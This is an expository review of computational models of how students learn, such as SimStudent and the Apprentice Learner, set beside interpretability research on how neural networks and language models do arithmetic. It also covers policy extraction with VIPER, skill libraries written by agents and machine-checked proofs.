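Here p is the probability that a student gets a step right, and θ is the student's general ability. The sum covers the skills that the step requires. For each skill, β is how easy it is, T is the number of earlier chances the student had to practise it, and γ is how much each chance helps. If a skill list puts an easy step and a hard one under the same skill, both steps get the same β and γ, and the model predicts performance on both badly.

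SimStudent's list of skills fitted the student data better than the experts' list of 12. Such a list can do better partly because SimStudent may need two rules where an expert sees one skill. For example, a rule that divides by the number written in front of x works for −3x = 6 but fails for −x = 6, where the −1 isn't written.

This is good evidence that SimStudent's rules can reveal differences in difficulty that experts miss, but weaker evidence that students have the same rules, because the statistical model uses only the labels, not the content of the rules. The researchers also used the experts' label for any step where no SimStudent rule applied.

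For fractions, the simulated learning curves start with too high an error rate. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) reports an average error of 53.8% for students on their first problem and 100% for simulated learners. The simulated learners started with whole-number addition and multiplication but no fraction skills, so they had to request a demonstration, which counts as an error. Most students had met fractions before.

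To account for students' prior knowledge, Weitekamp, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differential Error Types between Human and Simulated Learners*, used records from 117 students to estimate how much practice each had already had with each skill. They gave a simulated learner the same amount of practice before comparing it with the students. One version then started at almost exactly the students' error rate but learned 2.1 times as fast, measured by the average γ, so prior knowledge wasn't the only difference.

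### Kinds of error

Two learners can have the same error rate but make different mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence of how they learned than the error rate is. Studies of subtraction show how much detail researchers can aim for in a theory of learning.

VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, tested Sierra only on systematic errors. He left out slips, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3, because experts make them too. An automated analysis of thousands of students' work had found 76 kinds of subtraction bug. In one, Borrow-Across-Zero, the student skips a zero when borrowing instead of changing it to a 9.

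On 305 − 117, the student skips the 0 and borrows from the 3, leaving 2, then correctly works out 15 − 7 = 8. The middle column is now 0 − 1, so the student borrows again, leaving 1, and gets 9. The last column is 1 − 1 = 0, giving 98 instead of 188. The same student gets 315 − 117 right. The bug therefore predicts which problems the student will miss and every digit of the wrong answers.

VanLehn stressed that a bug describes an error without explaining it. His explanation, set out in his 1990 book *Mind Bugs*, begins with the order of the lessons. American schools taught subtraction in about ten lessons over three years, so a student might take a test before the lesson on borrowing from zero. That student knows that borrowing means reducing the next digit by one, but hasn't been taught what to do when that digit is 0.

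VanLehn calls this an impasse, and the student gets past it with a simple repair. One repair is to move left to a digit that can be reduced, which produces Borrow-Across-Zero. Another is to leave the zero alone and carry on, which gives 198. A student can switch repairs while the gap in their knowledge stays the same, which helps explain why bugs can come and go within a short time, even without teaching.

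A theory that could produce every conceivable mistake would match all 76 bugs without explaining any of them. Brown and VanLehn therefore restricted their 1980 theory of repairs so that it could not produce "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no student will ever follow them. VanLehn wanted Sierra to learn exactly the procedures that students acquire. He thought that even successful predictions weren't enough, so he also argued for each of the theory's assumptions against competing ones.

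Weitekamp and colleagues ran a coarser test of the same kind on the Apprentice Learner. They sorted the fraction errors of students and simulated learners into three types. For the problem 2/5 + 1/3, asking for help is a hint error. Writing 15 in the answer's denominator before converting the fractions is a selection error, because 15 belongs there later. Writing 8 there is an input error, because 8 isn't correct at any step.

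They tried two methods of when-learning, a decision tree and Trestle, a program that gradually forms concepts from examples.

| | Students | Decision tree | Trestle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint errors, as a share of errors in the first five opportunities | 5% | 8% | 26% |
| Input errors for each selection error | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Both mismatches have plausible causes. The programmers gave the simulated learners arithmetic functions that never fail, while students sometimes multiply wrongly, which adds to their input errors. A simulated learner asks for help whenever none of its skills apply, whereas a student may guess or try something that worked in a similar problem. It also never forgets anything, which may be why it learns too fast.

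An overall learning curve would have hidden these differences. Because the program keeps its calculations separate from its conditions, the researchers could also suggest which part to change. They warned against slowing the program down just to improve the fit, since a change with no basis in human psychology wouldn't make the program a better theory.

### Predicting the effect of new instruction

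Teachers and designers would most like to know how changing a lesson would affect what students learn. Patel, Liu and Koedinger (2016) gave 118 sixth graders 48 fraction problems each, in one of two orders. The blocked group finished all the problems of one type before starting the next, while the interleaved group got the types in random order. The interleaved group made more errors during practice but did better on a test afterwards.

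That reversal is harder to predict than a falling error rate, yet MacLellan and colleagues reproduced it in 2016 without training their models on any student data. To compare two theories of memory, they tested one version of the Apprentice Learner that remembered all its earlier training and another that recalled only the previous experience. Both versions reproduced the main effects, so the researchers couldn't use those effects to tell which theory was better. The version with complete memory generally fitted the students' detailed records better.

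MacLellan reported another comparison in 2025, using tutor records from 78 students and a test that 71 of them completed. Each student had a simulated counterpart that was given the same problems in the same order. The table shows how interleaving changed the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). A value below 1 means interleaving made correct answers less likely.

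| | Students (95% interval) | Simulated learners (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| During practice | 0.50 (0.28–0.89) | 0.40 (0.34–0.47) |
| On the test afterwards | 2.35 (1.0–5.52) | 7.75 (4.06–14.78) |

The effects go in the same direction for students and simulated learners, but their scores can be far apart. MacLellan's fitted model implies that, after blocked practice, a typical student had about a 59% chance of correctly adding fractions with different denominators on the test, compared with about 11% for a typical simulated learner. MacLellan attributes the gaps in absolute scores to the students' prior knowledge, and says that the learner model predicts the effects only qualitatively.

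He therefore also used a task for which prior knowledge was little help. Lee, Betts and Anderson (2015) had given 202 people recruited online number puzzles made of boxes and arrows, without telling them the rules. Some people got puzzles constrained so that only the correct procedure gave a whole number, while others got puzzles where wrong procedures could give one too. On the hard puzzles, people were right 19.1% of the time with the constraint and 8.8% without it. The simulated learners scored 19.6% and 10%.

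Lee and colleagues had suggested that the constraints helped because whole numbers are easier to work with than fractions. Both are equally easy for the simulated learners, but the constraints still helped them. MacLellan thinks the constraints help by reducing ambiguity. In one unconstrained puzzle, the number 4 could come from 7 − 3, 2 + 2 or 2 × 2, and only the subtraction was correct. This is the same difficulty as in the case of the program that was shown 2x + 2x becoming 4x.

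The simulation shows that the effect doesn't require easier arithmetic, although easier arithmetic may still help people. This is perhaps the best example of a simulated learner contributing to psychology, because it separates two explanations that are hard to separate in students.

MacLellan calls these results predictions because he didn't fit the model to the students' answers. But both experiments were over before he ran the simulations, and he knew how they had turned out. A prediction published before the students' lessons would be more convincing.

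### Models of individual students

Average results can also hide large differences between students. In *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning*, MacLellan and colleagues therefore tried to build a separate model of each student. A search program proposed what a student might already know, such as how to multiply fractions but not how to convert them, and settings such as how often the student guesses. It then simulated the student's first ten problems and checked how often the simulation correctly predicted whether the student's first attempt at a step would be right. It used the result to make a better proposal.

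After 20 rounds of this for each of 24 students, the tuned models made fewer prediction errors than a generic model that knew no fractions, as expected, since the researchers tested them on the same ten problems they had used for tuning. In a fairer test, they tuned models of 15 students on five problems each and tested them on the next 15. The tuned models again had a lower error than the generic one.

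MacLellan and colleagues note that students make few mistakes on later problems, which makes those problems easier to predict. A model that always predicted a correct answer might also have done well, but the researchers compared the tuned models only with the generic one. The test therefore shows that accounting for what students already know helps, but not that the models capture how each student learns.

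A designer can read a tuned model's list of prior skills, an advantage over a method that only estimates how much a student has practised. But the list may be wrong. For example, a student in the blocked condition might spend the first five problems adding fractions with equal denominators, which gives no evidence about whether the student can already multiply fractions.

MacLellan and colleagues also used a tuned model to predict the effect of a lesson that nobody had taught, in which problems would start in blocks and gradually become interleaved. For a student who had struggled with the original lesson, the model predicted that errors would fall to about 20% by the third opportunity to practise a skill, compared with the fifth with blocked practice and the fifteenth with interleaved practice. The researchers proposed to register the prediction publicly and then test it with students.

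### Anderson's argument

Even if a simulated learner passed all these tests, students might still use different rules. The psychologist John Anderson gave a general argument for this in 1978, during a debate about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. He argued that a theory of either kind could be made to predict the same behaviour as the other, so behaviour alone couldn't settle the question.

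A simple version of the argument divides a theory into three parts. E turns a problem x into an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into an answer. The answer is therefore D(T(E(x))). Now take any reversible code f for the internal representations, and build a second theory from these parts:

E′(x) = f(E(x)), T′(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y))), D′(y) = D(f⁻¹(y)).

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D′(T′(E′(x))) = D(T(E(x))) for every problem x. The two theories always predict the same answer, although they differ about what is stored.

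For example, a mind might store every number as its double. To add 1 and 2, it would store 2 and 4, add them to get 6, and halve this to answer 3. To multiply 2 by 3, it would store 4 and 6, multiply them to get 24, and halve this twice to answer 6. This theory is needlessly complicated, but no list of correct answers could refute it. Anderson concluded that psychologists would need decisive physiological evidence to tell whether the mind stores information as pictures or as sentences.

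One reply is that errors and learning data narrow the choice, because someone who has learned only part of a procedure makes mistakes that depend on its parts. If people stored doubled numbers, a beginner who forgot one of the halvings would say that 2 × 3 is 12, and this should be a common mistake. The Borrow-Across-Zero error similarly suggests that students learn to borrow from zero separately from ordinary borrowing.

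This reply works only if researchers also restrict the learning rules a rival theory can use. Let K be everything a learner knows, and let U(K, l) be what it knows after lesson l. A rival theory that represents this knowledge as K′ = f(K) can include a rule that updates K′ to f(U(f⁻¹(K′), l)). It will then predict the same mistakes after the same lessons, so Anderson's construction can imitate learning as well.

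Researchers can discourage such imitation by requiring one simple learning mechanism to work across many subjects. This is one reason it matters that the Apprentice Learner has learned a range of subjects from the same few operators. It is also why VanLehn wanted arguments for each assumption as well as a count of matching bugs. But this requirement favors simpler theories, and people may not learn in the simplest way.

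Some differences would remain even with these restrictions, such as whether a student copies the left or the right of two equal denominators. A researcher can read which one a simulated learner copies, but can't infer from that which one the student copies.

### Students simulated by language models

Language models can answer like a student without any theory of how students learn. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp and colleagues warn that a language model imitating a student can fool an undiscerning observer. They also cite a 2024 review of simulated learners by Käser and Alexandron, who carried out what they call a Turing-like test.

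Sounding like a student is also easier than making a student's mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used real online conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students. At each point, a language model had to write the student's next message. The table shows how often the model's message matched the student's in being right or wrong, and how often the model made the same mistake when the student made one.

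| Method | Right or wrong as the student was | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a similar conversation as an example | 59.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with time to reason | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on student messages | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the same conversation | 67.6% | 18.7% |

The models that relied on instructions mostly gave correct answers, which helped their scores in the middle column because students were usually right too. Training on real messages made a much smaller model sound more like a student and roughly doubled or tripled its rate of matching mistakes, but the rate stayed low. Even a summary of how the student behaved in the same conversation raised that rate to only 18.7%. No method could reach 100%, because students are partly unpredictable, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't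 know how high a perfect model would score.

More information about each student seems to help. *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the work of 2,000 high-school students in China on mathematics and physics problems and built a "Simulation Skill" for each student. This skill contains estimates of which concepts the student has mastered and readable descriptions of habits, such as typical errors or a tendency to stop early, whereas the skills in AI2T are rules for solving problems.

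A language model that used these descriptions matched the student's way of working 54.2% of the time and the student's final answer 40.1% of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed the descriptions of habits, the first figure fell to 35.1% and the second hardly changed, so those descriptions mainly help the model imitate how a student works.

The method updates a student's file only after the real student solves another problem, and it never counts simulated answers as evidence. The file can therefore follow the student's progress, but it has no mechanism for predicting what the student would learn from a new lesson. This matters because, as *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* argues, a simulation is valid only if it specifies both what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes.

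The language models in TutorGym responded to instruction, and their error rates fell much as students' did. Weitekamp and colleagues averaged the learning curves over all the skills in 30 tutors and compared them with those of 192 students. A language model can therefore pass a learning-curve test, at least when the curves are averaged this way.

It is less clear whether the models learned anything from the lessons, since the feedback may only have shown them where to write their answers. Any improvement also disappears when the program clears the prompt, which has room for about 20 to 30 earlier situations. The two models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at mathematics, which could make it harder for them to behave like beginners.

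Two papers from 2026 try to model learning more closely. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* proposes making a model unlearn material and then relearn it, which would at least give the model something to learn. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, both people and a language-model agent did better on new questions after more videos, but the agent stayed below the human level and its learning curve had a different shape. The human sample was too small to represent people in general.

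As of 2025, according to Weitekamp and colleagues, nobody had directly compared how well language models and programs like the Apprentice Learner reproduce students' learning curves. TutorGym makes this comparison possible. Repeating the experiment on blocked and interleaved practice would be a more demanding comparison, because to match the students, a language model would have to make more errors during interleaved practice than in blocked practice, and then fewer on the test.

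## What explicit skills can say about a neural network

Anderson thought that psychologists would need physiological evidence to learn how people store information. Such evidence is hard to get from a student. With a neural network, researchers can record every number inside it as it runs, change any of them, and see how the answer changes. They can therefore check whether the network follows the same procedure as a readable program that gives the same answers.

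Addition is a good test case because most people know a procedure for it. The rule learner in the earlier experiments adds column by column from the right and carries when a column reaches ten. If a language model also answers 95 to 36 + 59, the correct answer alone doesn't show that it carries a 1 too.

### A small network that adds with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. At first it memorised these and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it solved nearly all of those too.

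The researchers then worked out its method from the weights:

1. Turn each number a into an angle, wa, and store the angle's sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns.
2. Combine the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
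4. Repeat this for several values of k, add up the results, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, too many wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, which scores 1. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 with k = 14, but −0.99 with k = 35. If all five values count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the one that is 8 too high gets about 1.4.

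This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to possible answers. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This explanation is unusually complete, but the network had only one layer, and the researchers could run it on every possible problem in its task.

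The network's method has nothing like the columns and carries of written addition. A rule learner trained on the same problems might learn to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is too big. This rule would give the same answers as the network on every problem, but it would not describe how the network computes them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same task. The paper proposes a more abstract description that covers these mechanisms, but an abstract description leaves out some steps that someone studying a single network might want to know.

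Researchers' findings also depend on the terms they look for. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to an analysis suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and researchers can see that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had to discover these terms after training, whereas people chose AddNum's terms beforehand.

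### Addition in language models

Language models, which are far larger than Nanda and colleagues' network, pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit. They propose that the models combine the helix positions of a and b into the position of a + b, much as the small network combined angles.

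To test this, researchers used activation patching, which records part of a network's internal state on one problem and inserts it while the network works on another. If the output shifts towards the answer to the first problem, the inserted state contained information that the network uses. In GPT-J, inserting the whole state for one of the numbers raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the part that fits the helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much.

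The evidence is weaker for the calculation itself. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the test problems. When the researchers replaced the activity of these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the formulas achieved roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance. The researchers showed that certain layers receive the positions of a and b and produce the position of a + b. They couldn't isolate how the layers do this, but they suspect that trigonometric identities are involved.

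Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models quite differently. In their account, each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180, and another may respond to an even first number. No single neuron is enough to determine the answer, but together they favour 158.

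The parts of the network that Nikankin and colleagues selected account for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. This shows that they found the right parts, but not that they correctly described what those parts do. To test their descriptions, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern and then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems.

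The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is a simple hint in one account and a reading of the circle with period 10 in the other. The accounts differ on whether a single procedure underlies the hints, but in neither does the model add columns from right to left.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum as roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the final digit, 5. Together they give 95. The same last-digit mechanism helps the model fill in years in citations, where it adds a journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected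 if the model uses these features to add.

They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers found inside the model. Their explanation is that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

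Comparing mistakes might not reveal the difference either. Suppose the rough estimate had come out as 89 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85, which is also what a student would write after forgetting to carry the 1. Someone who compared only the answers could easily conclude that the network and the student had the same bug.

To trace these paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features. The substitute is approximate, so they add error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

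### Looking for the carry

An explicit procedure still helps researchers study a network because it gives them something definite to look for. If a network uses a carry, they should be able to find it, change it from 0 to 1, and see the next digit go up by one while the rest of the answer stays the same.

Qwen3-4B, a small language model, writes each answer from left to right, so it needs to know a carry before it has written the digits that the carry comes from. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave it sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity,

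Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, mistakes should occur mostly when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues give the probability of a mistake as

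Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the amount of noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. They estimated σ at about 0.05. The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Sums of the next two columns to the right | Φ | Correct carry | Predicted rate of wrong carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 11 | 1.51 | 1 | Almost 0% |
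| 11 and 0 | 1.10 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 and 2 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 9 and 8 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |

The formula explained 80% of the variation in the model's error rates. It predicts which problems the model will get wrong, as VanLehn's bugs do for students, but the errors have a different cause. A student who works from right to left has no reason to find a problem with a Φ of 1.02 harder than one with a Φ of 1.51, and the rule learner computes its carries exactly.

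The evidence that the model uses this quantity is weaker. Wen and colleagues averaged the model's final-layer states over cases where it wrote 4 with a carry of 1, and separately over cases where it wrote 5 with a carry of 2. Shifting other states along the line between these averages switched the answer from 4 to 5. But the two averages differ in both the digit and the carry, so the shift might have had this effect even if the model stored no carry.

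In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a stricter test on three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the internal states of the first and last versions. Dalton then swapped the relevant part of the model's state between pairs of problems that differed in the carry into one column. With the better of two methods, the last version gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs, and the first version in 1.6%. With the other method, the predicted answer never appeared.

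The model therefore contains information about the carry, but it may not use that information to calculate. The failed swaps don't rule out a carry either, because it might be spread across places that Dalton didn't change. As far as Dalton knows, nobody has yet shown that a reasoning model, one trained to write out its steps before answering, follows a conventional algorithm.

The written steps did seem to affect the answer. Dalton kept the model from looking back at two consecutive statements, one that worked out a carry and one that used it. In the last version, this changed the corresponding digit more often than hiding a random pair of statements did. Hiding only the second statement made little difference, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the first. Hiding both also disrupted other digits, so the effect may not be due to the carry alone. Still, these steps came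 before the answer and influenced it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation afterwards.

A similar swap worked much better for a different intermediate result. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 to February. It does not count around a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one. When the researchers moved the intermediate state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or oddly that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

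Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. It doesn't seem to use the circle of months for the sum, although the circle is real and a researcher could easily have built an explanation around it.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that about halfway through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, the answer to a three-digit sum comes to depend almost entirely on the model's state at the last position of the prompt. From there, Yan could edit single digits of the answer, such as changing 423 to 453. The right edit for the tens digit depended on the hundreds digit, whereas in a rule a digit means the same whatever its neighbour is. Yan's account covers only the stage after the model has brought the two numbers together, so it doesn't explain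 how the model gets the sum.

According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The models in these studies are also small by current standards, and larger ones may do addition differently.

### Explicit copies of networks

Researchers can train a readable program to imitate a network instead of analyzing the network's internals. Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, a popular method for this, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a network that chooses actions, such as one that drives a simulated car.

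VIPER needs the network's choices and also its Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the reward to expect from following the network from the start. The method works as follows:

1. Let the network act for a while and record the situations it encounters.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose, and add it to the training data.
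3. Draw a sample from all the data so far, giving each situation a weight of V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between the network's choice and the worst possible action.
4. Train a decision tree on the sample.
5. Let the new tree act, record the situations that it encounters, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

For example, suppose that on an empty road the network's expected reward is 50 for driving straight on and 49 for changing lanes, so the weight is 1. Behind a stopped car, the expected reward is 48 for changing lanes and −20 for driving on, so the weight is 68. The second situation will therefore appear far more often in the sample, and the tree's limited number of tests will mainly serve to avoid crashes. On empty roads, where both actions earn nearly the same reward, the tree may often choose differently from the network.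 A tree can therefore perform almost as well as the network and still fail to predict many of the network's choices.

The fifth step deals with compounding mistakes, a problem that affects any copy. Suppose a tree agrees with the network in 99% of the situations that the network encounters. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 200 steps without a disagreement is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. One wrong turn may take the car close to the kerb, where the network never drives. The tree has no examples from there, so it may make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar. A test on recordings of the network's own driving would still show 99% agreement, because the recordings don't include these situations.

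Bastani and colleagues use an exact result that supports measuring on the copy's own situations. If the tree π̂ acts for T steps, its total reward falls short of the network's by

T × the average of [V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))],

where the average covers the situations that the tree itself encounters. If the average loss is 0.05 per step, a run of 200 steps will earn 10 points less. An average over the network's situations doesn't have this guarantee.

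VIPER's trees can still be hard to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from DAgger, an older method that ignores Q-values, but don't achieve the best balance of size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a VIPER tree may grow too deep to work through by hand, even though a computer can always list the tests behind a particular action. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act at once, so a reader has more than one tree to follow.

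Even a copy that always agrees with a network may work differently. For example, a decision tree trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to two-digit sums might test whether the last digits add up to ten or more. A reader could use the tree to predict the model's answers, but would be wrong to conclude that the model makes the same test. This matters less if the tree replaces the network, because the reader is then inspecting the program that makes the decisions.

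### Skills that language models write

Language models can also write explicit skills themselves. Many now work as agents, carrying out tasks by operating software such as a web browser. After a task, an agent can save part of what it did for later use, much as the Apprentice Learner creates a skill from a demonstration.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) describes agents that save such skills as short programs. The system first cleans up the record of a task, and a language model writes one or more functions that combine several actions, such as the clicks needed to search for a product review. The system then rewrites the record to use the new functions and deletes the original actions that came after them, because these might complete the task even if a function had failed. If running the rewritten record still solves the task, the agent can use the functions in later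 tasks.

This check catches functions that don't work at all, but it has the same weakness as learning from a single demonstration. The function `open_marketing_reviews` contains the fixed names of two links, "Marketing" and "All Reviews", so it works on the website where the agent learned it but would probably fail on one with other labels. A reader can see this problem in the code, as with the stored 90 in "write 90". Another function, `search_reviews`, can search for different reviews and is more widely useful.

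Some systems save skills as text instead. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compares text skills with code skills. After a task, or after each part of one, the language model writes either a note with a description or a Python function with a name and a description. When the agent retrieves a skill later, the system adds it to the model's prompt as a message. If the skill is a function, the system also loads it so that the model can run it by name.

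Whether a skill is a Python function or a note affects what a reader can learn from it. Python runs a function exactly as written, but a note has an effect only through the network that reads it. The network may apply the note correctly, apply it incorrectly or not use it. The table compares both forms with a rule such as AddNum.

| | What the skill does | What it acts on | When the agent uses it |
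|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the Apprentice Learner | The rule determines this. | The rule determines this. | The rule's conditions determine this, along with the method for choosing between skills. |
| Function in a skill library | The code determines this. | The code may fix it, or the language model may fill it in. | The language model decides. |
| Note in a skill library | The language model interprets the note. | The language model decides. | The language model decides. |

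McDermott's renaming test shows how much a function still depends on the network. If someone renamed `search_reviews` to G0034, the code would work as before. But the language model uses a function's name and description to decide when to call it, so the model might stop using the renamed function or use it for the wrong task. An agent's behaviour can therefore be hard to predict even when every function in its library is clear.

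Designers can move more of these decisions into the code. *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026) combines Python functions with predicates, such as a statement that one object contains another. A function that checks a predicate before it acts has a visible precondition, although the language model may still choose whether to call the function. As in the earlier systems, the agent adds a skill to its library only after testing it.

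For a skill in either form, a higher success rate would show that the library helps, but not that the agent follows each skill as a person would read it. To test that, researchers could change one instruction in a note and see whether the agent's actions change to match. Dalton's experiment, which hid written steps from the model, is a test of this kind.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of network output that people can verify without understanding the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method that only adds and multiplies ordinary numbers can compute the permanent of a matrix in a number of steps that grows polynomially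 with the size of the matrix. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Lean checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but they don't have to trust the network that wrote the proof. Lean's check is also much stronger than the one for an agent's skill, because a proof covers every case the theorem mentions, while a skill may pass after working once on one website.

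A mathematician can study the proof to learn why the theorem is true. But the proof doesn't show which ideas the network tried and abandoned, or what led it to the ones that worked. The network's written reasoning might offer clues, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason to be careful with them. Researchers would have to test these clues by intervening in the network, a method that has so far only partly explained how language models add two small numbers.
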